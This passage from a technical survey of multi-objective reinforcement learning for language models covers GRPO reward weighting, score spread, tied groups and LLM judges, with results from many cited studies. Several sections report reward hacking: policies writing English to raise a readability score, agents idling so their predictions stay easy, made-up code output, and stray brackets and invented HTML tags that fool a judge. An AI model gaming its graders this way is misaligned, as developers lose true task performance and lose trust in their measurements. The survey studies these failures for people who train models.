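Ichihara and colleagues tested the other kind of spread by training three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward was an equally weighted sum of BLEURT, a learned metric that compares the translation with a reference, and jReadability, which estimates how easy a Japanese text is to read. Both metrics always give the same text the same score, so the policy can learn from differences in score between answers. Throughout training with GRPO, jReadability had the larger standard deviation.

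The last column of the results shows how often GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that took no part in the training, preferred the trained model's output to the untrained model's:

| Model | Training | BLEURT | Readability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | – |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | – |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
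| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered translation quality in all three models, although only Llama ended up worse than before training in the overall comparison. The readability score falls when a text uses difficult Japanese words, so Llama could raise it by writing in English. A tenth of the way through training, Llama translated a sample sentence about technology into Japanese, scoring 0.33 on readability and 0.69 on BLEURT. By a third of the way through, it responded with a simpler English sentence, which raised readability to 0.99 and lowered BLEURT to 0.57. The model trained with MO-GRPO wrote Japanese and scored 0.40 on readability and 0.69 on BLEURT.

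The English answer earns a total of 1.56 and the Japanese one 1.09, so GRPO was successfully maximising the reward it had been given. In all three models, the GRPO policy's two average scores add up to more than the MO-GRPO policy's. The reward's optimum is misplaced, partly because the two scores differ in spread. Readability can vary much more than BLEURT, so with equal weights a gain in readability can outweigh a large loss of accuracy.

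Larger groups made the problem worse. When the number of samples per prompt for Sarashina went from two to six, GRPO's readability score rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and its BLEURT score fell from 0.67 to 0.64. One would expect this if training consistently favored readability, whereas more samples should have helped if the problem had been noise.

English-to-Chinese translation gave a similar result with another readability score, TRank. After GRPO, 68.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese, up from 14.7% before training. The share was 70.7% with Dr. GRPO and 5.6% with MO-GRPO.

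Ichihara and colleagues then repaired the readability score itself by adding a heavy penalty for any output not in Chinese. With GRPO, the share of non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2%, BLEURT ended slightly above its starting value, and the win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%. MO-GRPO's win rate was only slightly higher, at 74.0%. The repaired score still varied more than BLEURT, so it presumably still steered the training, but towards better translations. A score with a large spread is most harmful when the policy can raise it without doing the task.

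Rescaling also worked with a fixed mean and standard deviation for each score, instead of values recomputed for each group. In another English–Japanese run, Ichihara and colleagues estimated these values once, on older data, and this prevented the collapse almost as well as MO-GRPO did. In German-to-English and Russian-to-English translation, GRPO never improved the other score at the expense of translation quality, and its final results were about the same as MO-GRPO's.

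The instruction-following experiment comes closest to judge dominance, because it pairs a reward model with a rule. The reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, scores general quality and tends to score long answers higher. The rule gives its maximum score of 1 to answers within 10% of the reference's length and less to answers outside that range.

| Model | Training | Reward model | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|
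| Qwen | None | 5.55 | 0.42 |
| | GRPO | 5.81 | 0.36 |
| | Dr. GRPO | 6.24 | 0.34 |
| | MO-GRPO | 5.51 | 0.44 |
| Llama | None | 5.26 | 0.42 |
| | GRPO | 5.56 | 0.37 |
| | Dr. GRPO | 5.90 | 0.34 |
| | MO-GRPO | 5.28 | 0.42 |

GRPO and Dr. GRPO raised the reward model score at the expense of the length score. MO-GRPO left both scores nearly unchanged, which Ichihara and colleagues consider the right outcome when two objectives conflict, but this also means training achieved very little. No outside grader compared the answers, so the experiment shows which score dominated training but not which model is better.

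Dr. GRPO went further than GRPO here but less far in the Japanese translations, although the theorem gives both the same correlations. Update size probably explains this. Dr. GRPO does not divide by σ, so its updates are larger than GRPO's when the total varies by more than one point, as it can with an unbounded reward model, and smaller when it varies by less.

### Spread and the speed of learning

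Spread also determines how fast a policy can learn from a score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies training on a single reward model and defines its *reward variance* as the variance of its scores over the answers a policy gives to a prompt. This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random answers, so it measures how far apart the scores are, whereas accuracy measures only whether the reward model ranks the answers correctly.

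They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of the order of

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance falls to a thousandth of its value, this minimum time grows tenfold. The bound applies both to the reward used in training and to the true quality behind it. It holds no matter how accurate the reward model is, because a policy gets almost no gradient from scores that barely differ. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, which real runs only approximate.

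Razin and colleagues tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, an openly available language model, with several reward models rescaled to a common range. A separate, stronger reward model stood in for true quality. One of the training reward models ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them similar scores, with a variance of 0.11. The others had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and correctly ranked only 59 to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. True quality rose significantly more slowly under the perfectly accurate model than under less accurate ones.

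After one pass through the data, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the trained reward and 0.83 with the gain in true quality. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain in true quality, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models. The advantage of high variance did not last in longer runs, where true quality levelled off sooner under the inaccurate models and sometimes fell.

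A second experiment used publicly available reward models. RM-Gemma-2B's scores had the highest variance for every policy tested, and they rose the most during training. The model was also inaccurate, so the gains did not carry over to true quality. In a weighted sum, the score from a judge like this would rise quickly while correctness lagged behind.

The theory needs adjusting for GRPO. Most of these runs used RLOO, which compares each answer with the others in its group but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, so even a group with little total spread gets full-sized advantages. But all the scores share one divisor, so the model still learns a score with a small weighted spread more slowly than the rest.

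This may be part of why tripling the weight on syntax made the syntax of Llama's process diagrams worse. Rombach and colleagues suggest that the model's diagrams already had similar syntax scores, so a reward that depended mostly on syntax ranked them by trivial differences. They also suggest that all three scores come from the same diagram, so pursuing one disrupts the structure the others depend on.

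The influence formula does not show which of these explanations is correct. Tripling a weight can only raise that score's correlation with the advantage, so syntax had more influence on the updates, but the policy still got worse at it. Rombach and colleagues could have tested their first explanation by measuring how much syntax scores varied within groups during training, but they did not report this.

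## What happens when all sampled answers are equally right or wrong

If every answer in a group has the same correctness score, subtracting the group's mean reward removes correctness from the advantages. In such a *tied group*, only the auxiliary scores determine which answers become more likely. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which also comes only from the auxiliary scores, so even trivial differences in them produce full-sized advantages.

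Suppose four answers to a prompt are all wrong, and a judge gives them 0.50, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.50. No other auxiliary score varies.

| Judge's weight | Weighted leads over the mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, +0.002, −0.002, 0 | 0.00141 | 0, +1.41, −1.41, 0 |
| 0.01 | 0, +0.0002, −0.0002, 0 | 0.000141 | 0, +1.41, −1.41, 0 |

The weight multiplies both the lead and the standard deviation, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. If two of the four answers were right and correctness were the only score, each right answer would get an advantage of +1. Here, a wrong answer gets +1.41 for a lead of 0.02 points.

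The weight does matter in groups that mix right and wrong answers. With two right answers out of four, the standard deviation would be about 0.5, and at a weight of 0.1 the same lead would add only 0.004 to the advantage. In the tied group, it adds about 350 times as much.

The small constant in the denominator, ε, limits the cancellation. With it, the advantage is

w × (score − mean score) ÷ (w × spread of scores + ε)

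With ε = 0.000001, the larger advantages at a weight of 0.01 are ±1.40 instead of ±1.41. The weight would have to fall to about 0.00007 before ε halved them. With ε = 0.0001, they would be ±1.32 at a weight of 0.1 and ±0.83 at 0.01.

If several auxiliary scores vary, reducing all their weights by the same factor still changes nothing. Reducing only the judge's weight gives format or length more influence, but gives correctness none.

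The same arithmetic applies when all the answers are right. If their auxiliary scores vary at all, some right answers must get negative advantages. *GDEPO* (2026) shows that this can also happen in groups with both right and wrong answers. Developers may want to favor the clearer of two right answers, but the weight no longer controls how strongly the update favors it.

### How common ties are

If a policy is right with probability p, a group of G answers is tied with probability

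p^G + (1 − p)^G

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses this formula to explain why training on correctness alone stalls on hard problems. In a group of eight answers, the chance that all are right or all are wrong is under 1% when accuracy is 50%, but 66% when accuracy is 5% or 95%.

They also counted the prompts on which every sampled answer was wrong. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, these made up 45.6% of MATH and 82.9% of DAPO-MATH, a harder collection. After one pass of training, the shares were still 39.9% and 78.2%. (Their main runs with this model cut answers off at 512 tokens, which may have raised the figures.)

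Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, independently derived the same cancellation. They had no reference answers, so they rewarded agreement with the group's most common answer. They also gave agreeing answers a small bonus based on the model's own token probabilities. Agreement is worth 2 points and the bonus at most 0.05, so in a mixed group the bonus can never rank a disagreeing answer above an agreeing one. But in a unanimous group the bonus's coefficient roughly cancels, even when the unanimous answer is wrong.

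Their results suggest this is not always harmful. The two versions of the bonus raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 2.03 and 2.08 points, although training lasted only two passes over 30 problems.

### The Dark Room experiments

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a collapse caused by tied groups. The main experiments trained Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks with up to 50 steps per attempt. Completing the task earned a reward of 10, and failing earned 0. At each step, the model also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location, and a program checked the prediction.

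If Φ is the accuracy of a prediction, from 0 to 1, each step earned

λ × (Φ now − Φ one step earlier)

with λ usually set to 0.1. Over a whole attempt, the terms in between cancel, so the total is at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success. This looks like the potential-based shaping described earlier, but that guarantee requires a potential that does not depend on the policy, and Φ scores the policy's own predictions.

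Wang proves that λ cancels when every attempt in a group fails. Each reward is then C + λs − p, where C is the shared task score, s the prediction part and p the penalty for invalid actions. Subtracting the mean removes C:

advantage = [λ(s − mean s) − (p − mean p)] ÷ (spread of λs − p, plus ε)

If λs varies much more than the penalties p, and its spread is much larger than ε, the advantage approaches (s − mean s) ÷ (spread of s), which does not depend on λ. If λ is so small that the penalties vary more than λs, they mostly determine the update instead.

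The amplification was stronger than in the four-answer example because the training code standardised the rewards of individual steps, pooling up to 200 per group. One value among n can be at most (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean, which is 1.5 for four values and about 14 for 200. The cap of 0.1 on the total gave no protection because the code divided by the spread of the step rewards, and these kept fluctuating even though their sum was small.

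The 4-billion-parameter model ended with success rates of 1.0%, 0.0% and 1.0% with λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, compared with 49.5% without the prediction reward. The advantages in all-failed groups reached about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, so a tenfold change in λ made no consistent difference.

The collapse reinforced itself because staying in one place makes the next observation easy to predict but also makes the task fail. Failure produces more tied groups, and so more updates based on prediction alone. In a run with groups of eight, the share of groups in which every attempt failed rose from 50–60% to 100%. A collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one. It made fewer invalid moves than the healthy model but solved no tasks. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that minimises surprise does not just sit in a dark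 room.

Wang then changed one part of the setup at a time. The second column below averages the last six checks during training, and the third comes from a separate test on 140 games:

| 4-billion-parameter run | End of training | 140-game test |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without the prediction reward | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| GRPO with the prediction reward | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% | 52.9% |
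| Neither prediction reward nor division | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Prediction reward, all-failed groups dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |

When training ran without the division from the start, success matched the baseline, so the division was necessary for the collapse. Removing the division after a collapse left success at zero for the next 50 steps. The prediction reward gave no measurable benefit.

The failure did not require exact ties either. On WebShop, a shopping task with partial credit, the prediction reward lowered the success rate from 60.4% to 1.0% in an easy version and from 29.2% to 0.5% in a hard one. Removing the division restored the success rate to 59.4% in the easy version.

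Whether training collapsed also depended on the algorithm. It collapsed with GiGPO, which compares answers in finer groups but still divides by each group's spread. It did not collapse with PPO, RLOO, or REINFORCE++, the last of which divides by the spread of the whole batch. Most of these results come from one run each, and all from one model family.

### Predicting which signals are dangerous

Wang derives a *variance criterion* from these runs. An extra signal is dangerous to the extent that it keeps varying within groups while its variation dominates the advantage, regardless of the signal's average size.

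Three other rewards gave the criterion a mixed record:

- Self-reported confidence soon stopped varying, and training did not collapse, as predicted. But the final test gave 38.6%, below the baseline's average of 44.1% over three runs.
- A reward for improvements in prediction accuracy should have stopped varying once the model mastered the task. Accuracy levelled off at 92% and kept fluctuating, and the run ended at 28.1%.
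- A reward for correct recall also kept varying, so the criterion predicted harm. Its final test gave 44.3%, level with the baseline.

The second result contradicted an earlier version of the criterion, which used only the variance left at the end of learning. The current version was therefore partly fitted to the results it explains. The runs also logged only batch averages, so the signal's share of the spread within groups was never measured directly.

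When random numbers with the same variance replaced the prediction score, success fell to 23.4% but never stayed at zero. The full collapse seems to require a signal that the policy can control, not just variance.

Wang also offers a rule that warns of collapse once the policy's outputs have become less varied, prediction accuracy has reached 95%, and attempts last at least 95% of the maximum length. Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs, then applied the rule to fourteen others. It detected all three collapses among them, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, with one possible false alarm among the eleven healthy runs.

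This record is incomplete because several later collapses were never scored against the rule, including the run with λ = 0.03 and both WebShop runs. The rule also does not cover two collapses of the 8-billion-parameter model, which learned the predictions through a supervised loss instead of a reward. In those collapses, attempt length did not reach the maximum, so the third condition was not met.

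### From a checked signal to a judged one

These experiments did not use a judge, so applying their results to judges is an inference. A judge's weight certainly loses its effect in a tied group, because the cancellation is algebraic and holds for any score. It is less certain that training then collapses. That depends on whether the policy can raise the judge's score without solving the problem, and on whether doing so makes ties more common.

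The size of the effect may also differ. When each answer gets one total score, no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.5, well below the 5 to 9 that Wang measured. The early-warning rule would need replacing, because a judged run has no prediction accuracy to monitor.

### Why division amplifies noise

Dividing by a small spread also amplifies any random variation in a judge's scores. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, derive what this does to GRPO. For K answers to a prompt, the expected squared error of the estimated gradient is at least

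(1/K) × (noise variance ÷ reward variance) × (average squared length of ∇ log π)

The reward variance includes the noise, so the ratio is the fraction of the variance that is random, and it cannot exceed 1. When it equals 1, the update is still full-sized but carries no information.

In the example with four wrong answers, the judge's scores have a variance of 0.0002. If regrading the same answer typically moves its score by 0.01, the noise variance is 0.0001, half of the total. Lowering the judge's weight shrinks both variances by the same factor, so noise still makes up half of the total. In a group with two right and two wrong answers and a judge's weight of 0.1, noise would make up about four millionths of the variance.

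Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* and test it with a learned score. They argue that division helps when differences in reward are reliable and does harm when rewards are noisy and close together. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user requests with a reward model and no correctness checker, so, as in a tied group, only the learned score could separate the answers.

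| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate: with division | AlpacaEval win rate: without | Creative writing win rate: with division | Creative writing win rate: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Quality × variety of wording | 48.5% | 53.8% | 65.3% | 71.9% |
| Quality × variety of meaning | 51.6% | 55.2% | 69.7% | 68.8% |

Removing the division helped in five of the six comparisons, and the one loss is well within the margin of error. It made little difference in mathematics with a binary checker. These results are the closest evidence here for judge-like scores, but they do not isolate noise as the cause, because removing the division also changes the overall size of the updates. The win rates also come from another language model, GPT-4o.

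Tasks with random outcomes give a separate reason not to divide by the group's standard deviation. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found that this division makes GRPO overestimate the value of overconfident predictions. Without it, the updates were approximately unbiased.

### Dropping tied groups

Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that these algorithms differ in how they handle the standard deviation of a group's rewards. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero.

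Discarding tied groups prevents auxiliary scores from determining their training signal, but wastes the computation used to sample them. On DAPO-MATH, it would discard about four groups in five. In Wang's run, it removed between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step. Training ended about ten points below the baseline, although the gap was only 2.2 points in the 140-game test.

The filter should check only the correctness scores. Once a judge's score is part of the sum, the totals in a group are almost never exactly equal, so a filter that looks for equal totals will let through most groups whose answers are all equally right or wrong.

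*RAGEN-2* uses a softer filter. It ranks prompts by the variance of their total rewards and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share of all the variance, such as 90%. This would remove the four wrong answers in the example, but not a group tied on correctness in which a judge's scores vary widely.

With GRPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, the filter raised peak success by 9.0 points on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban but lowered it by 3.0 points on FrozenLake, where the agent slips at random. Luck causes much of the variance there, so high variance is a poor guide to which prompts are informative. Filtering also cut the time per step on Sokoban by 26% to 41%.

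### Dropping the division

Without the division, the larger advantages in the four-answer example are ±0.002 at a weight of 0.1 and ±0.0002 at 0.01, so the weight again controls their size. No samples are wasted. This fix also worked best in Wang's experiments.

Removing the division by the standard deviation slows learning on prompts where right answers are rare, because the division enlarges their updates. The baselines in *RAGEN-2* suggest the effect can be large. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, reached 23.2% on FrozenLake, compared with 70.9% for GRPO, though their results on the other three tasks were within a point of each other. Removing the division also doesn't reduce judge dominance in mixed groups.

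### Using a second grader only when the checker is silent

*VeriGate* still trains on groups in which every answer is wrong, using a process reward model, a network that grades each step of the reasoning. Each step receives the sum of its own grade and all later ones, and the method standardises these sums within the group. Groups with both right and wrong answers get ordinary GRPO on correctness, and all-right groups get no update.

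Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each method. Averaging their results over six mathematics benchmarks gives:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8% |
| DAPO | 24.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |
| VeriGate without the gate (step grades on every prompt) | 21.7% |

The first three methods used correctness alone, so the table does not show how well they limit the influence of an auxiliary score. It does show that the gate helps, since the same step grades lowered accuracy when they also replaced correctness in groups with both right and wrong answers. Adding a weighted correctness score to the step grades on every prompt gave no consistent improvement.

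The reported gain of about 20% over GRPO is an average of relative gains and amounts to 3.0 percentage points. Most of the gain comes from AMC, a small set of competition problems, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%.

Another experiment trained only on MATH problems for which every sampled answer was still wrong after one pass of GRPO. Further training with GRPO gave 20.0% on MATH500, while VeriGate gave 35.0%. Full-sized updates from a learned grader can therefore be useful in tied groups if the grader's scores reflect progress towards a solution.

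The method requires running a second model, and it relies on that model in groups where nothing else can correct its errors. Agrawal and colleagues prove that raising or rescaling all of a prompt's step sums together leaves the advantages unchanged, and they present this as protection against reward hacking. The same cancellation made λ useless in the Dark Room experiments, and it does not protect against reward hacking when the policy finds a style that raises the grades of some wrong answers more than others. The process reward model was also least reliable on DAPO-MATH, where all-wrong groups were most common.

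## What an LLM judge adds to the sum

A judge's grades influence training through their differences within a group. These differences can reflect real quality, random variation, or a preference of the judge that the policy can satisfy without doing the task.

### Credit for answers the checker rejected

Most judges give partial credit, so an answer that fails the check can still earn something. Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, call this a "gradient leak". Their system, SMITH, trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write small tools, each made up of a Python function and a schema that tells a model how to call it. In an early configuration, a tool's reward was

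format (0 to 1) + share of test questions answered correctly with the tool + 0.5 × judge's score

If the schema named a function that was missing from the code, the format check gave zero and ended the attempt, while the judge's scoring rule only halved the judge's score. A broken tool that the judge scored at 0.4 would get a reward of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Tam and colleagues argue that such rewards reinforce broken tools, and they recommend setting the judge's score to zero whenever the checker gives zero.

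They argued that this leak existed but did not measure it. By their own account, attempts that failed the check ended before the judge scored them, so these tools could not have received the 0.2.

Even if a broken tool received the 0.2, it would rarely be reinforced, because 0.2 would rarely exceed the group's mean. The average reward in the seven reported training steps was between 1.36 and 2.12. In a group of eight, one working tool that receives 2.0 keeps the mean above 0.2 even if the other seven receive between 0 and 0.2.

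A constant floor can have no effect. If six tools score 2.0 and two broken ones score 0, GRPO gives each broken tool an advantage of −1.73. Giving the broken tools 0.2 instead raises the mean and shrinks the spread, but the advantage is still −1.73. Partial credit matters most in tied groups where every answer has failed, and judges may be least reliable there. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) trained policies on an LLM judge's comparisons and found that the judge was near chance when comparing the almost equally bad failures that dominate early training.

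Between steps 5 and 7 of the SMITH run, the share of tools that failed the format check rose from 2.6% to 28.6%, and the average reward fell from 2.12 to 1.40. Tam and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't involve a leak: code with several helper functions had earned high scores from both the judge and the test questions, and the model took this style so far that it stopped including the function named in the schema. They did not test it in a separate run.

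They also recommend writing the checker's rules into the judge's prompt with a graded example of a violation, letting the checker enforce anything it can check exactly, and logging each kind of failure separately. Separate logs would have helped them diagnose the collapse but not predict it, because at step 5, just before it began, the share of tools with a missing function name was 0.0%, the lowest of the run.

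The judge still improved the final system, which passes the judge's score to the optimiser separately instead of adding it to the other rewards. On kinds of task not used in training, accuracy was 78.3% with the judge and 67.8% without it. On a hard set of questions about tables, accuracy was 40.4% with the judge and 18.3% without it. The judge made no difference on questions about images.

### When nearly everything gets full marks

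Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, split problem solving between two models. A planner, which they train, writes the reasoning, and a frozen executor turns it into an answer or a program that a checker can grade. The planner's reward is

0.5 × checker's result + 0.5 × quality × uplift

Quality is a grade from 0 to 1 for the reasoning. Uplift is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it.

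Suppose a judge gives all reasoning the same quality grade, c. If the executor succeeds with probability q when it has the reasoning and q₀ when it does not, the expected reward is

0.5q + 0.5c(q − q₀) = 0.5(1 + c)q − 0.5cq₀

The last term is the same for the whole group, so the baseline removes it. The factor 0.5(1 + c) does not change the order of the answers. On average, the reward therefore ranks reasoning exactly as the checker alone would.

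A real judge came close to this. Han and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a grading rubric, and it gave the top score to 573 of 600 logged samples. They also trained a scorer to distinguish good reasoning from copies with a planted error. The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter planner on four code benchmarks:

| Added to the checker's result | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.3% |
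| Prompted judge's grade × uplift | 51.5% |
| Trained scorer's grade, without uplift | 51.5% |
| Trained scorer's grade × uplift | 54.9% |

The prompted judge's run was an accidental control because its grade was almost always 1, which made the reward close to the checker's result plus uplift. Measuring uplift did not improve accuracy by itself. Accuracy improved only when the grade also differed between good and bad reasoning. But the trained scorer's grade did not help when it was added directly to the checker's result. Both runs scored 0.7 points below the checker alone, a difference of only about nine problems out of 1,200, so they are weak evidence of harm.

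A judge whose grades are nearly constant can still affect training when its grade is added in a plain sum. If 4.5% of grades fall below the maximum, independently of one another, about 31% of groups of eight contain at least one lower grade. When the responses in a group tie on the other rewards, a single lower grade can produce a full-sized update.

### When the same content gets different grades

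Judges have more room for inconsistency when they weigh several interests at once. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, study this with travel plans for groups. A judge has to estimate how satisfied each traveller would be, uᵢ, and decide how much that traveller counts, wᵢ. If it makes errors δᵢ in the satisfactions and ηᵢ in the weights, its score is

score = Σ(wᵢ + ηᵢ)(uᵢ + δᵢ) + ε

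where ε is any remaining error. If the three kinds of error are independent and average zero, and the satisfaction errors are independent of each other, the variance of the score for one plan is

Σwᵢ²Var(δᵢ) + Var(Σηᵢuᵢ) + remainder

The first term comes from misjudging how satisfied people are, and the second from shifting the weights between them. The remainder contains ε and the interaction of the other two errors.

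Shifting the weights changes a plan's score only if some travellers are happier with it than others. Suppose a plan satisfies one traveller at 9 out of 10 and another at 3. With equal weights it scores 6.0, and with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 it scores 6.6. If both travellers were at 6, it would score 6.0 either way.

Zheng and colleagues took 60 plans for two to eight travellers, rewrote each one 55 times without changing its content, and had three judges score them. For plans of medium or high quality, the variance in scores across rewrites was 0.59 with two travellers and 1.10 with eight. Scoring the same text repeatedly gave a variance of 0.42 with eight travellers. In a separate test with one of the judges, shifting weights explained only 2 to 7% of the variance, so most of the inconsistency had other causes.

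They also calculate how often such errors give an advantage the wrong sign. In a group of eight, suppose an answer's true quality is one standard deviation from the group's mean. If the judge's errors have the same variance as true quality, the answer's advantage has the wrong sign 14% of the time. If their variance is four times as large, it has the wrong sign 30% of the time.

This calculation treats the errors as random, but some of them may not be. Google's Gemini-3-Flash gave the same scores when it rescored an identical plan, yet its scores varied more than the average judge's across rewrites. If the judge consistently scores one order or phrasing higher, training can teach the policy to write its plans that way.

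### Why noise averages out and preferences do not

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grading errors, calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. Suppose a grader randomly passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. Right answers then earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.7 but still favours right answers.

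A judge's systematic preference for some answers raises their average grade, and more samples make this difference clearer. For example, a judge's grades might vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, and it might also grade answers in a confident tone 0.2 points higher. The difference between the average grades of N confident answers and N hesitant ones then has a random part with a standard deviation of 2√(2/N). That is 0.28 points for N = 100, which is enough to hide the 0.2-point preference, but 0.028 points for N = 10,000. A run of 500 steps with 1,024 answers per step samples about half a million answers.

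Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested both kinds of error on sums of decimal numbers, where they could always compute the true accuracy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which started at about 20% and reached about 90% with a perfect checker. Then they planted errors in the checker:

| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | slower progress, similar final level |
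| Rejects right answers in a common format | slower progress, similar final level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | collapses to nearly zero |

The two keywords had different effects because they came with different behaviors. Models rewarded for "Certainly" mostly put the word in front of correct arithmetic, while models rewarded for "python" wrote code they could not run and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues predict the outcome from how common a trigger is before training and the average true advantage of the answers that contain it. Common triggers with a negative average advantage tend to cause collapse.

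The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well training went. In one experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the true value, whether above or below it, and accuracy levelled off. When it accepted them on only one side of the true value, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo.

Random errors can also do harm. In Yu's experiments, which used comparisons between attempts instead of scores, flipping 25% of the comparisons at random made training collapse, although in theory this only halves the signal. The same share of errors had little effect when they fell mostly on near ties. Noise averages out only if the run collects enough samples before it ends or goes wrong.

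In the earlier example with seven right answers out of eight, the judge's weighted variance was 0.16 and that of correctness was about 0.11. If half of the judge's variance is random, only 0.08 reflects consistent differences between answers. The judge then still accounts for most of each update, but correctness has more influence than the judge on the direction of training over many updates.

If the judge grades each answer twice, with independent randomness, the covariance of the two grades within each group estimates the consistent part of their variance. This doesn't work for a judge that always repeats its grade exactly, and it doesn't show whether the judge's preferences are sensible.

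### Runs where the judge's score rose and accuracy fell

The clearest case comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and replaced the correctness checker with a judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which graded each answer's correctness from 1 to 5. The judge's prompt even included the right answer. The table shows true accuracy on the test problems:

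| Training | 0.5B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Correctness checker | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Judge | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, with a penalty for moving away from the original model | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, with a penalty on large gradients | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the smaller model's judge score kept rising sharply after its true accuracy had peaked, because the model had learned to get undeserved high scores by using excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. The larger model, also trained without a penalty, lost nearly all its accuracy. With either penalty, training on the judge's score left both models more accurate than at the start.

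These runs show what a weak judge can reward, but they don't show what training on a weighted sum would have done. A checker in the sum would have given the wrong answers no credit for correctness, and the result would have depended on the weights and on how many groups were tied.

Judges that do well on a fixed test can still fail in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier fine-tuned to grade mathematical answers. After about 450 training iterations, the policy's reward from this verifier rose well above the reward GPT-4o would have given. The GPT-4o reward then fell steeply, and so did accuracy. The same verifier without fine-tuning did not cause this instability.

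*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) traces some failures to very simple text. Judges often accepted answers that contained only an opening phrase for a line of reasoning, or only a symbol. In one collapsed run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Majority voting over several judgments was not a reliable defence, as one would expect if the judgments share the same preference. Larger judges were often easier to fool. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped considerably.

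A more accurate judge did help in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The experiments used medical and scientific questions, with a panel of stronger models as the reference. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 76 to 82% of judgments and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. When GPT-OSS-120B was the judge in training, its reward stayed close to the panel's. Even so, the panel rejected 15 to 28% of the rubric items for which the policy had newly gained credit, though this share did not grow during training.

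Developers can miss such errors if they use the same judge for training and evaluation. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), answers that passed a checker earned a bonus if a judge also rated them highly. The bonus generally improved measured response quality, but training and evaluation used the same judge prompt. A method without a judge did better on 10 of 11 measures for one model and on 7 of 11 for another.

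Some of these failures may be predictable. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar V (2026) trained models to explain decisions under access rules, a task where a program can compute exactly which reasons are sufficient. The experiments replaced that program as the grader with seven flawed graders, including an LLM judge. The kind of failure that followed was predicted by an audit of each grader's errors and a short pilot run that showed how often the reward reached its maximum.

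### Seven scores in training, one judge in selection

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, tried to prevent style from compensating for errors by scoring each reasoning step on seven qualities, including logic, factual support and new information. If logic and factual support both reached 0.5, the step earned a weighted average of all seven scores. Otherwise it earned the lower of those two. The full reward was

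3.0 × correctness + 0.5 × format + average step score

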